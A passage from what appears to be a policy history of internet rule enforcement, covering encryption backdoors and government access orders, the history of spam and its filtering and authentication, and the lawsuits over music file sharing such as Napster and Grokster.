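An intruder can take over a backdoor of this kind. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Outside researchers found that the firewalls used Dual EC and that the intruder had replaced Juniper's constant with another, which probably let the intruder read customers' traffic.

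The export-grade ciphers caused similar trouble by accident, because engineers had left them in web software to keep new programs compatible with old ones. In the FREAK attack of 2015, an attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. A bug made many browsers accept the weak key even though they had not requested it. Many websites reused one key for days, so breaking it once could expose many visitors. When researchers announced the flaw, about 37 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would still supply an export-grade key.

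Logjam exploited a flaw in the web's encryption protocol, not just a bug in some browsers. It attacked the method Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, which depends on a large prime number. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4 percent were vulnerable, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. The researchers spent a week on calculations for that prime and could then break any one connection in about a minute.

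Browser makers and website operators fixed both flaws by refusing the old keys, which their software had not needed for years. Retiring ciphers is a recurring job. In December 2026, *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) called for an urgent industry push towards better algorithms after that week's news about some of those in use.

### Police hacking, metadata and company records

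Software always has flaws that governments can find or buy, and investigators could use them to break into one suspect's device without weakening encryption for everyone. Specialists call this lawful hacking when a court has authorised it. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a terrorist's iPhone, but dropped the case after a third party reportedly got into the phone through a flaw.

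Supporters of lawful hacking argue that it uses existing flaws, so nobody has to build new ones, and that its cost limits it to important cases. Critics object that an agency must keep a flaw secret to continue using it, which leaves everyone else exposed. In 2017 criminals, or a hostile state, used a Windows flaw that had leaked from the NSA to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

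Encrypting a message hides its contents but usually not its metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Telephone and internet companies keep many of these records, and investigators can demand them and read them without decryption.

Companies often held the contents too. Gmail, for example, encrypted messages on their way to Google, but Google could read them once they arrived. PRISM, which began in 2007, gave the NSA e-mails, chats, photographs and files from Google, Facebook, Apple and other American companies. According to one leaked document, it had yielded more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Journalists first described it as direct access to the companies' systems, but Google and Apple denied giving such access. Whatever the exact arrangement, Jarvis and Martin observe that getting data from the companies probably made it unnecessary to break encryption or obtain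 anything like key escrow.

### How encryption became the default

Engineers had long believed they should design against this kind of access. In 1996 the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a largely volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, publicly opposed both export limits and key escrow. In 2000 the task force decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. In 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, it declared mass surveillance a technical attack that designers should work against where possible. No court or agency enforced these positions, but an engineer who ignored them faced objections from colleagues, whose agreement a new standard needs.

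This norm worked against the purpose of the old rule, and it was not enough to spread encryption. Engineers held these views in 1996, yet in 2015 fewer than half of the pages loaded in the Firefox browser were encrypted. By 2020 the share was about four in five.

In between, a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began giving websites the necessary certificates for free, and Google's Chrome browser started to label unencrypted pages "not secure". In 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, for a billion users. Companies also had a commercial motive, because Snowden's leaks had damaged foreign customers' trust in them. The engineers' norm helps explain why good designs were ready when companies wanted them. Ordinary people began to use encryption without having to think about it because of lower prices and new default settings.

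The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Jarvis and Martin discuss, calls such companies "surveillance intermediaries". They can insist on formal procedure, lobby in public, or redesign a product so that they have nothing to hand over. Redesign matters most to investigators because a valid court order is useless against a company that does not hold the key.

### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has tried to make Apple keep the keys to its customers' online backups. Apple normally stores these keys in its own data centres and can unlock the backups when the law requires it. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature leaves the keys for most data only on the customer's devices. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to assist investigators. The government secretly issued one to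 Apple, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users.

American officials objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China. Britain reportedly withdrew that notice and issued a second one. According to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026), Britain limited the new demand to users in the UK after losing the first dispute. Apple challenged the second notice too.

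For almost two years ministers would not confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, three Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice, and rejected the claim that saying so would harm national security. They did not publish the notice's contents or decide whether it was lawful. A hearing on its lawfulness is due in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It will consider whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security features that a company offers its customers.

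A government spokesperson said the notice simply requires Apple to keep an ability it has had for years. That is roughly what has happened for new customers in Britain, who cannot turn the feature on, so Apple still holds their keys. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off but had no deadline as of late November, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple still offers the feature everywhere else.

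### Scanning and decryption plans in the European Union

The European Union has been arguing since 2022 over a law against child sexual abuse material that could require companies to scan private messages. The European Commission's original proposal included encrypted messages. A company can't read an end-to-end encrypted message in transit, so it would have to inspect the message on the sender's device before encryption, which is called client-side scanning.

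Governments have so far accepted weaker measures. In July 2026 the EU renewed a temporary regulation that lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028 but still exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn and the social app Yubo scan messages under these rules.

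The permanent law was still unsettled in early December. Negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from it, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A document leaked on 1 December then showed that Ireland, which was chairing the talks among member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported the German Bar Association's warning that this could open the way to client-side scanning. By 1 December, 594 scientists from 34 countries had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They argued that current detection methods are unreliable and that scanning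 on the device would defeat the purpose of encryption. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December.

For criminal investigations in general, the European Commission (2025) promised to present a plan in 2026 for lawful access to encrypted data, and to provide new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. Inside Privacy noted that the Commission gave no sign that it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption. In September 2026, Canada's Senate was considering a more direct approach, Bill C-22, which would require companies to maintain surveillance capabilities. Kolaja and Maheshwari (2026), in *Open letter from European civil society organisations on encryption and privacy threats*, urged the letter's recipients to press Canada to remove that requirement before the Senate finished considering the bill.

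### How much access governments regained

Hacking and orders to companies replaced part of the access that the export limits had protected. The limits kept encryption weak on many foreign computers at once. Hacking takes skilled staff and reaches one target at a time, so agencies can handle only a limited number of targets, like the ticket-writer in Kleiman's example. Orders to companies reach far more people, since one notice to Apple affects every new customer in Britain, but they yield only what the company can unlock. No public figures show whether intelligence agencies read a larger share of foreign messages now than in 1995.

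Governments have therefore regained the ability to enforce rules mainly against large companies with customers, staff and assets within their reach. A criminal can still avoid those rules by using a free program such as PGP. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that most criminals would not bother to switch services even if they knew the police had access. If they are right, an order that is easy to avoid can still be worth issuing, because most criminals will keep using the service it covers.

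Jim Dempsey, who worked on encryption policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jarvis and Martin that in the 1990s the export limits stayed in place unless somebody changed them. Today strong encryption stays in place unless a government acts, and each attempt has to overcome opposition from companies far larger than those that defeated key escrow.

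## Spam, 1994 to 2026

Almost everyone with an e-mail account wants rules against spam to work, whereas the export limits on encryption never had such wide support. Spam is advertising or fraud sent in bulk to people who did not ask for it. Each extra message costs the sender almost nothing, but recipients and the companies that carry their mail have to store, sort and delete it.

Popular support did not make the rule against spam easier to enforce. Early internet users tried to shame spammers, and legislatures later passed laws against spam, but it kept coming. Inboxes are usable today mainly because mailbox providers such as Google and Microsoft discard or set aside most spam before anyone reads it.

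### Shaming and cancelling on Usenet

Before the web became popular, much of the internet's public conversation took place on Usenet, a collection of discussion boards called newsgroups that dated from 1980. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), it was decentralised, so users could read the newsgroups through any of many servers. Users expected one another to post only messages that fitted the newsgroup's subject. People who ignored this got angry replies, and their local administrator might close their account.

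On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, a married couple who practised law in Arizona, advertised their services for the "Green Card Lottery", a draw for US residence permits. Applicants only needed to send in a postcard with their name and address, according to a WIRED article quoted in *30th anniversary of spam?* (Greenspun, 2024). The advertisement went to more than 5,500 newsgroups, most of which had nothing to do with immigration.

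*Talking With The Inventor Of Spam*, a later post on Techdirt, describes an instant backlash. Complaints overwhelmed the couple's internet provider, which closed their account. But Canter was pleased with the response. The couple estimated that the posting earned them between $100,000 and $200,000, a figure repeated in Today I Found Out's *This Day in History*. They then published a book telling other businesses how to do the same. In it, they argued that internet users' customs had no legal force and that entrepreneurs could ignore them. Canter still seemed unconcerned in an interview eight years later.

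Other users turned to deleting spam. Usenet let an author withdraw a message by sending a "cancel", an instruction for every server to remove the original. Most servers did not check who had sent the cancel, so volunteers could forge one for somebody else's advertisement. The best-known volunteer, the anonymous Cancelmoose, began in mid-1994, announced each round of cancellations and answered criticism. The Jargon File's entry *Cancelmoose[tm]* records near-unanimous support among readers of the newsgroups that discussed Usenet abuse.

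Volunteers came to rely on a numerical score, the Breidbart index, to avoid judging what a message said. For each copy of a message, they took the square root of the number of newsgroups it appeared in, and they added up the results. They could cancel any message that scored 20 or more. One copy shared among nine newsgroups scored 3, while separate copies in 5,500 newsgroups scored 5,500.

None of this transferred well to e-mail, where each copy goes to a private mailbox and a volunteer cannot recall it. Shaming also had little effect on people with no reputation to lose. Canter and Siegel wanted customers, and the outrage gave them free publicity. Most later spammers hid their names. In 2002 opponents of Alan Ralsky, one of the largest spammers, published his home address and signed him up for every mailing list they could find. Ralsky complained, but Hanselman (2002), in *Internet spammer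 Cant Take What He Dishes Out*, noted that Ralsky had just bought a $740,000 house with money from spamming.

A norm against spam can also fail when almost everyone follows it, because one spammer can reach every user, whereas an illegally parked car takes up only one space. If ten million people use a network and only one in 100,000 is willing to send spam, those 100 people can still fill every mailbox.

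### The CAN-SPAM Act

By 2003, 36 American states had passed laws against spam. Twenty-two of them required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which would have made filtering easy, according to Rebecca Coyne's 2026 essay *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology. Twenty-six let recipients sue. California and Delaware went further and banned commercial e-mail unless the recipient had opted in.

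Congress replaced most of this with the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, which took effect on 1 January 2004. It set up an opt-out system, in which an advertiser may write to anyone until that person objects. The main requirements were:

- The sender must not falsify the message's origin or use a deceptive subject line.
- The message must identify itself as an advertisement, give a postal address and offer a working way to opt out.
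- The sender must stop within ten business days of a request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, was mainly responsible for enforcement. State officials and internet providers could also sue, but ordinary recipients could not. A state could claim up to $250 for each unlawful message, usually up to a limit of $2 million, and a court could triple that amount for deliberate violations. In the penalty inequality, F was therefore large, but p, the chance of having to pay it, was tiny. Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff for enforcement.

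The Act also overrode state laws on commercial e-mail, except for rules against deception. California's opt-in law was due to take effect on the same day as the Act, and FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributes much of the industry's support for it to the pre-emption of state laws. Congress reasoned that an e-mail address does not show where its owner lives, so a law-abiding business could not tell which state's rules to follow.

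Most spammers ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. MX Logic, which sold e-mail filtering, checked random samples of 10,000 messages throughout 2004 and found that about 97 percent of spam broke the law, as SC World's *Spam proliferates despite year-old CAN-SPAM Act* reported. Monthly compliance ranged from 0.54 percent in July to 7 percent in December, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005). MX Logic had a commercial interest in the law's failure, but compliance was also low in a smaller independent sample. Of 1,133 advertisements that arrived in five e-mail accounts in June 2004, only 14.3 percent had an informative subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. By the autumn of 2006, this had dropped to 5.7 percent of 801 messages.

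Congress had also asked for a plan for a national do-not-email list, modeled on the do-not-call list for telemarketers. The FTC advised against it in June 2004, voting five to zero. Honest advertisers would have respected the list, but the commission expected spammers to use it as a directory of working addresses, turning it into a "National Do Spam List". FTC chairman Timothy Muris said it would be "virtually impossible to stop them" (Internet News' *Do-Not-Spam List Great For Spammers*). The FTC told Congress that engineers first had to make it impossible to falsify a message's origin, and it held a summit on the subject that November.

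The FTC was more positive about the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2005, when it reported that spam volume had begun to fall. But it conceded that better filtering might explain more of the decline than the law did (Mark 2005, *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working*).

### Was a stronger law possible?

Coyne argues that the law failed because Congress made it weak. An opt-out rule relies on recipients to discipline advertisers by unsubscribing or ignoring them, but a sender who pays nothing per message loses nothing when most people ignore it. In 1991 Congress had banned unsolicited advertising by fax, and the courts upheld the ban, partly because it stopped advertisers from shifting their costs onto recipients. Coyne asks why Congress could not have treated e-mail the same way. The Direct Marketing Association had warned that heavy regulation could "strangle electronic commerce at birth", and Congress overrode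 stricter state laws and left recipients with no right to sue.

Coyne draws a parallel with AI companies, which object to a "patchwork" of state laws much as e-mail marketers did. President Trump has since issued an executive order that makes some federal broadband grants conditional on states repealing AI laws the government considers too onerous. Coyne fears that the public will again conclude that a technology can't be governed after Congress has stopped the states from trying.

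The usual reply is that no American law could have reached most spammers. Chief Marketer's *Non-compliance with CAN-SPAM Widespread* cites MX Logic's estimate that as much as 69 percent of daily spam came from "zombies", home and office computers that spammers had hijacked. The owner of such a computer usually doesn't know it is sending spam, and the person controlling it may live in another country. AOL, then a large internet provider, saw a 10 percent increase in spam from overseas after the Act. Coyne acknowledges that spam is hard to trace and does not claim that the states would have ended it.

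The 97 percent figure supports the reply more than it supports Coyne. CAN-SPAM required little more than an honest return address and a working opt-out, and spammers who refused even that would hardly have asked for consent. Letting recipients sue would have increased the number of cases that people could bring (K in the swamping model), but most recipients could identify spammers no better than the FTC could. The European Union adopted an opt-in rule in 2002, and Europeans still received plenty of spam. The fax ban was easier to enforce because sending faxes in bulk tied up telephone lines, cost money and left billing records.

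Coyne's argument is stronger for companies with a known name and address. They mostly obey the opt-out rule and would probably have obeyed an opt-in rule, so Americans would now get less unsolicited marketing from them. Americans would still have needed filters for spam from other senders.

### Blocklists and filters

The Act explicitly preserved internet providers' right to refuse certain types of message. It also included a finding by Congress that federal legislation alone could not solve the problem and that technology would be necessary.

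Administrators had been refusing mail from known spammers for years, and in 1997 some of them began to publish shared blocklists. A computer that delivers mail has to reveal its numeric internet address, because the receiving server needs somewhere to send its replies. The receiving server looks up the address on a blocklist and can reject the message before accepting any of its text. Blocklist operators find many addresses with spam traps, which are e-mail accounts that no real person uses, so anything arriving there is probably spam.

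Blocklists let administrators penalize people who did not share their norm. If a provider tolerated spammers, other networks might refuse its honest customers' mail as well. Spammers responded by moving to botnets, networks of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. A botnet can send from thousands of addresses with no history of spam.

Other filters examine the message itself. In a Bayesian filter, which the programmer Paul Graham popularised in 2002, the software counts how often each word appears in known spam and in wanted mail. The ratio of the two frequencies is the word's likelihood ratio. Suppose "Viagra" appears in 5 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of wanted mail, which gives a ratio of 50, and "refinance" appears in 2 percent of spam and 0.2 percent of wanted mail, which gives a ratio of 10. If spam and wanted mail are equally common, the odds before reading are 1 to 1. For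 a message that contains both words,

odds of spam = 1 × 50 × 10 = 500 to 1

The probability of spam is 500/501, or 99.8 percent. The filter can train on each user's own mail, so a pharmacist's copy will learn that "Viagra" often appears in legitimate messages.

The multiplication assumes that words appear independently. When words tend to occur together, the filter counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. Losing a wanted message is worse than having to delete an advertisement, so filters usually require a high probability of spam before they act. Spammers exploit this by adding harmless text. If the same message also contains two words that are each 20 times more common in wanted mail, the odds of spam fall to 500/400, or 1.25 to 1, which is a probability of only 56 percent.

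### How many messages it takes to make a sale

Spammers kept sending despite the filters, so somebody must have been buying. To find out how many people bought, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over part of an existing spam campaign (*Spamalytics*, 2008), because no spammer would give them sales figures and they could not lawfully send spam of their own.

The researchers targeted Storm, a botnet with three layers. A few master servers issued orders, "proxy" computers relayed them, and "worker" computers sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm accepted as proxies. When orders passed through these machines, the researchers changed the web links so that anyone who clicked would reach a harmless copy of the advertised site. Storm would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway. One of the copies was an online pharmacy where visitors could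 fill a shopping basket but got an error message when they tried to pay. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, 21 March to 15 April 2008 | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that workers tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that recipients' mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site, excluding automated ones | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

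That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The researchers also added their own test accounts to the mailing lists to see how much spam got past the filters. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, about one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one in 760.

Blocklists also caught Storm's computers quickly. Of 40,864 that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on one widely used list, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. But a great many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection, and Storm's messages got through.

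The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5 percent of Storm's workers, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign earned around $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 on active days. The campaign would have earned about $3.5 million a year if Storm had sent the spam every day. These estimates are rough, because chance alone could easily have produced 20 or 38 orders, and other campaigns may have done better or worse.

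But spammers for hire charged about $80 per million messages, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 to send this many, roughly ten times what the orders were worth. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's owners were selling the drugs themselves and paying only to maintain the botnet.

Filters alone do not shut down such a business. If better filtering halves the share of messages that get through, a botnet owner can recover the lost sales by sending twice as many, at very little cost. Kanich and colleagues observed that filters had pushed spammers to do this. It is harder for a spammer to replace the means of taking customers' money.

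### Pressure on the spammers' banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the stage of the business where spammers had the fewest alternatives. Between August and October 2010 the researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam and followed them to identify sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. Most spammers worked on commission for "affiliate programmes", which supplied the website, took the payment and arranged delivery. With their card issuer's cooperation, the researchers placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money.

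Web addresses cost as little as a dollar, and hijacked computers that could host a site cost even less. The sellers shipped medicines from many suppliers, mostly in India. Banks were much harder to find. The 76 purchases with usable payment records went through only 13 banks. Weighted by the volume of spam, three banks handled payment for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60 percent.

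A seller who loses a bank needs days to replace it. The researchers found no payment company that would open an account for such a business in less than five days. Banks also hold back part of a risky customer's revenue for months to cover refunds, and the seller can lose this money if the account closes. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers, as they had already done with online gambling.

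The card networks and the owners of brand names soon tried something similar. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) describe how it worked:

1. An investigator for the brand owner bought something from the suspect site.
2. The card network used the payment record to identify the seller's bank.
3. The network told the bank to deal with the seller or face fines, and in the last resort exclusion from the network.

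The researchers tracked 40 affiliate programmes over two years with test purchases of their own. They compared 48 merchant accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had stopped working without any known complaint. After an account stopped working, they recorded where the programme's next payment went:

| What happened next | Without a complaint | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | about 11% |
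| Payment through a different bank | 46% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Overall, complaints mainly drove sellers from bank to bank, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld revenue. The effect differed widely between products. Among software sellers, successful purchases stopped completely after 38 percent of complaints, against 18 percent where nobody had complained. For pharmacies the share was 13 percent after a complaint and 18 percent without one, so complaints did not make a halt more likely.

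The software campaign began in November 2011. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, names Microsoft in slides as the company behind it. Within days, one affiliate programme announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum declared that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later wrote that all the software programmes had closed. A Latvian bank that several sellers used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so Microsoft's campaign did not cause all of the disruption. But Microsoft went after every programme and complained about each new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once. Brand owners complained less systematically about pharmacies, which were also more numerous and more profitable. One pharmacy affiliate nevertheless wrote that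 "Visa is burning us with napalm".

Sellers then tried to stop investigators from making test purchases. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned new customers to check their orders before charging a card. By 2016, sellers of counterfeit goods could buy what a USENIX talk (2016) called "bullet-proof" card processing, which let them keep taking payments despite complaints. Google (2015) still counted disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and pirated software shops among its academic partners' successes. Payment firms have since pressured companies that host AI models.

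Pressure on banks therefore replaced the law for one line of business, at least for a time. McCoy and colleagues measured whether shops could take payments, not how much spam people received. Fraudsters who steal passwords or spread malicious software don't need a merchant account, so pressure on banks does not affect them.

### Proving where a message came from

E-mail's original design let senders put any address in the "From" line, including someone else's. The authentication that the FTC called for in 2004 now consists of three checks. All of them rely on the domain name system, the public directory where the owner of a domain such as bank.example can publish information about it.

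- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares this list with the numeric address of the computer that is delivering the message. It checks the domain in the return address for undeliverable mail, which most readers never see. SPF often fails when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the list.
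- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The sending server calculates a short digest of the message and signs it with a private key. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the directory and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the signed parts on the way, the check fails. This is an application of the public-key methods that Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976.
- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** The receiving server checks that the domain which passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the visible "From" line. The owner of that domain also publishes an instruction for messages that fail: deliver them as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

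Suppose a fraudster owns fraud.example and sends a message that claims to come from bank.example. The fraudster can authorize a server to send mail for fraud.example and put that domain in the hidden return address, so the message passes SPF. The message can also carry a valid DKIM signature from fraud.example. It still fails DMARC, because the domain used in both checks doesn't match the bank's. If the bank has asked for such messages to be rejected, a receiving server that follows the instruction refuses it.

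Spammers can also authenticate their own domains. Of the more than 1.2 million spam messages that MX Logic examined in January 2005, 13 percent came from domains that had published records for SPF or a rival system, according to FMLink's *MX Logic reports 13 percent of spam messages use email authentication schemes*. Authentication still helps because it gives a domain a reputation that others cannot easily use. A mailbox provider can then judge mail by the domain's past behavior without knowing who is behind it, whereas a court would need an identified defendant.

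### The mailbox providers' own rules

For almost twenty years these checks were largely voluntary. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require them of anyone who sends mail in bulk, and Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. Google's rules for bulk senders resemble a stricter version of CAN-SPAM:

| | CAN-SPAM Act | Google's rules |
|---|---|---|
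| Who must comply | Anyone who sends commercial e-mail | Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts |
| Proof of origin | No false information about origin | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Time to honour an opt-out | Ten business days | Two days, with a one-click link in marketing mail |
| Complaints from recipients | No limit | Fewer than 0.3 percent of messages |
| Penalty | A lawsuit | Google delays or rejects the mail, or sends it to the spam folder |

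These rules are a kind of private law. A company writes them, decides who has broken them and punishes violators, without a legislature or court. The swamping problem doesn't arise because software can check every message at almost no cost, so a violation is very likely to have consequences. The email providers also control a chokepoint, since few businesses can afford to lose every customer who uses Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook. A newsletter publisher who might have risked a lawsuit under CAN-SPAM therefore has a strong reason to make unsubscribing easy.

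The limit on complaints comes close to what opponents of spam wanted from the law, because it depends on whether recipients object, regardless of the subject line or postal address. But the company that sets the limit also sets the standard for mail that recipients want, and a sender who thinks the filter has made a mistake may have nobody to appeal to.

### Spam in 2026

Filtering has not stopped people from sending spam. MX Logic put spam at 77 percent of the mail it handled in 2004, and Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate of 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. Coyne gives a current estimate of 160 billion a day, nearly half of all e-mail. These figures come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that spam has become a smaller share of mail even though the number of spam messages has not fallen.

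Much less spam reaches the people it is meant for. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, malicious software and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If it misses one in a thousand, about 15 million a day still get through. Messages advertising pills are a nuisance, but a single one that tricks an accountant into paying a false invoice can cost a company a lot of money. Spammers have also moved to text messages, search results and social media.

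Much of the burden of this arrangement falls on people who run small mail servers, such as university departments and hobbyists. They have to set up all three checks correctly and keep their servers off the blocklists. Even then, the large providers may distrust a server because it sends too little mail to build up a reputation, or because a spammer has used a neighbouring address. Many organisations have given up and pay Google or Microsoft to handle their mail, which strengthens the companies whose filters made it hard to run an independent server. CAN-SPAM doesn't help small operators, because it doesn't affect the providers' blocking policies.

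Language models have made it easy to write fluent spam in any language, with different wording for every recipient. This weakens filters that look for repeated phrases or bad spelling. In the Bayesian example, the odds stay at 1 to 1 for a message that avoids both telltale words. Spammers had already automated much of this by 2008, when Storm's software used a template to vary the text of each message. Language models have probably changed personal fraud more, since somebody once had to research each victim and write to them individually.

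Spammers who write better messages still need a trusted domain and a clean internet address, and providers can still count how many people report the messages. Providers also use language models. Google said in 2024 that a model trained on spam and phishing let Gmail block 20 percent more spam. A fraudster who sends a few well-written messages from a hijacked account with a good reputation is harder to stop, because the account passes all three authentication checks and sends too little to stand out.

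## Music file sharing, 1999 to 2009: lawsuits, norms and copy protection

Spam recipients help filters work because they don't want the messages, but when people copied songs from strangers over the internet, neither side wanted the copying stopped. The person who offered the file kept a copy, and the person who took it saved the price of a CD. Only the record company, which had no part in the exchange, objected.

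Before file sharing, record companies seldom needed to enforce their copyrights against the public. Lemley and Reese (2004), in *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation*, explain that anyone who wanted to sell pirated records in quantity used to need a factory and a network of sellers. Few people did this, and they were worth suing. A student who taped an album for a friend lost the company one sale at most. By 2000, a student could supply thousands of strangers at almost no cost.

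CD sales in the United States fell by more than 6 percent in 2001, nearly 9 percent in 2002 and just over 7 percent in 2003, according to *P2P and the Future of Private Copying* (Yu, 2005). Some scholars doubted that file sharing was the main cause, since revenue in 2003 was about what it had been in 1997, but the record companies were sure it was. They sued the companies behind the file-sharing networks, then the users, and also tried to sell music in a form that people could not copy.

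### Napster's central index

A college student wrote Napster in a few months and released it in 1999. A user installed the free program, picked a user name and put music files in a folder. At each login, the program sent the names of those files, but not the music, to Napster's servers, which combined them into an index of the files available from everyone online. When another user searched for an artist or a song, the server returned a list of matching file names. Once this user chose one, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held it, and the two computers transferred the file directly.

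Napster indexed the songs on its users' computers but never stored them. The Ninth Circuit still held, in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), that the record companies would probably win their case against it. The court reasoned that Napster knowingly helped people infringe copyright, because the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster also stood to profit from infringement that it could limit by searching its index and closing users' accounts.

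The judges in the Napster case said a company was not liable merely for running a network that people might misuse. In 1984 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Sony responsible for what people taped on its video recorders. But Napster could look up a song in its index as easily as any user, while Sony could not see what its customers taped.

The index also made the court's order effective. As Napster blocked songs, users had less reason to log in, and each user who left removed more songs from the network. Napster shut down its network in July 2001. The record companies had needed only one lawsuit to stop file sharing on a service that had 70 million users at its peak.

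### Networks without a central index

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft engineers, listed what any large copying network needs: a source of files, connections to carry them, storage, devices to play them on, and a way to search. The engineers argued that legal action could disable only a search index that covered the whole network. The networks that followed Napster had already begun to remove or disperse that index.

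| Network | How a user found a file | What a court could close |
|---|---|---|
| Napster (1999) | The company's servers searched one index | The servers, and so the whole network |
| Gnutella (2000) | Each user's computer passed the request on to others | Companies that distributed the programs |
| Kazaa (2001) | Users' faster computers, called supernodes, indexed the files on computers around them | Companies that distributed the programs |
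| BitTorrent (2001) | Websites listed small files that told a program where to find the song or film | Individual websites, which others could replace |

Gnutella was a published set of rules for exchanging files, and anyone could write a program that followed them. To join, a new user needed only the address of one computer already on the network. Early versions were slow because each search generated so many messages. Kazaa reduced this traffic by sending searches to supernodes. BitTorrent cut a file into pieces, and each downloader shared the pieces they had while fetching the rest, so a popular file became easier to get as more people downloaded it.

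These designs did not make users anonymous, because anyone who downloaded a song, including an investigator working for a record company, could see the internet address it came from. Wu wrote that the designs left copyright owners able to enforce their rights only against a multitude of individual users.

### The Grokster ruling

Copyright owners first tried to hold the distributors of the new programs liable. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had won nearly all their earlier cases against file-sharing companies. But the Ninth Circuit ruled for two distributors, Grokster and StreamCast, because neither kept an index of files and so neither knew of a specific infringement when it could act on it.

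The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). It held that a company is liable for its users' infringements if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The justices found signs of this intent in both companies, which had courted former Napster users, had not tried to develop a filter, and earned more from advertising as more people used their programs, mostly to infringe.

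Grokster closed that November, but people went on copying. By the time of the ruling they had downloaded the two companies' programs well over 100 million times, and installed copies worked without the companies. The ruling depended on what a distributor intended. The court left open whether someone could be liable just for releasing a program that people mostly used to infringe. Justice Breyer thought not, as long as about a tenth of the files were lawful and that share might grow, while Justice Ginsburg found the evidence of lawful use too weak. A programmer who kept quiet about piracy therefore had a reasonable chance of staying within the law.

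Some companies responded to legal pressure by adding filters, and users moved to programs without them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's history of the lawsuits (EFF, 2008) says that most computer science undergraduates could by then have put together a new file-sharing program in a few weeks. EFF opposed the record companies in several of these cases, but the succession of programs supports its point.

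### Suing 30,000 people

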